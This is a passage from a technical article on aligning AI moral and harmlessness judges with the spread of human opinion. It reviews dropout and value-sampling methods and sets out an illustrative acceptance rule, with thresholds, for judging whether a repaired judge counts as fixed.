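At the 10% dropout rate, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to human preferences, seven moved away and one stayed the same. This measure compares average preferences, such as how strongly people favour saving the young, so it does not show whether a model was uncertain about the right dilemmas. Without dropout, most models were about as confident when choosing between more and fewer lives as when choosing between swerving and staying on course, although people have a strong preference only in the first case. Kwon and colleagues warn that dropout made some preferences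 less human, and suggest that models should learn uncertainty from data instead of having it injected.

In Dynamic Moral Profiling, Russo and colleagues used human explanations to add variety to a model's moral judgments. For each topic, they estimated how often people cite each of 60 moral values. Before each judgment, they drew a few values at random in those proportions, put them in the prompt with weights, and asked the model to judge the dilemma using them. One run might stress honesty and family, and the next autonomy.

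The average gap between human and model shares fell from 22 to 8 percentage points, which the paper reports as a 64.3% improvement. Value diversity, measured by entropy, rose 13.1%, from 0.46 to 0.52, compared with 0.57 for people. The share of the models' mentions that went to the ten most common values fell from 81.6% to 51.3%.

On the dilemmas that divided people most, the gap fell from 31 points to 5. That figure alone is weak evidence, since a coin flip would also be off by about 5 points if the human shares ranged evenly from 40% to 60%. Over the whole dataset, a coin flip would be off by about 25 points, so the overall gap of 8 is good evidence that the method did more than add noise. The entropy of the values rose at every level of consensus, but people's reasons were also more varied than the models' at every level, so the rise is not a fault.

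The gains may be smaller on new dilemmas, because Russo and colleagues estimated the values from all the human explanations in the dataset, including those for the dilemmas they tested. The method also leaves the judge unchanged, so without the added values in the prompt, its answers would be as narrow as before.

### An acceptance rule written in advance

A developer who decides what counts as a repair after seeing the results can pick whichever measure improved. Sumit and colleagues avoided this by writing their rule for screening methods into their scripts beforehand. A method advanced if its AUROC was at least 0.03 above that of standard self-training and its accuracy was no more than 0.01 lower. Single-pass training passed in its first run but fell short on the average of three runs, which is a good reason to require several.

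A rule for a repaired harmlessness judge might look like the one below. The thresholds are illustrative, and a developer would need to adjust them to the size of the anchor set and the noise between training runs.

| Measure on anchor items not used for the repair | Illustrative threshold | If the judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the human majority on clear items | At most 1 percentage point below the first judge | Hold back |
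| Average confidence on clear items | Within 0.03 of the share of people who agree | Recalibrate |
| Within-item variance on contested items | 90% to 110% of the first judge's | Recalibrate if the judge still separates clear from contested items; otherwise retrain |
| Average distance from human shares on contested items | At most 0.02 above the first judge's | Send these items to people, and retrain on their verdicts |
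| Rank correlation between the judge's entropy and human entropy | At most 0.05 below the first judge's | Retrain |
| Combined frequency of rare reasons chosen in advance | At least 75% of the first judge's | Hold back, and retrain with human explanations |

The judge must meet every threshold in each of three training runs. If the first judge was far from people's views, the human shares should replace it as the baseline.

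Both superficial repairs in the ten-item example would fail. After entropy matching, variance on the contested items is only 71% of the first judge's, and confidence on the clear items is 0.04 too low. With coin flips, the figures are 61% and 0.08.

The developer should also limit the number of attempts and keep some anchor items unused until the final test, because each attempt gives a useless repair another chance to pass.
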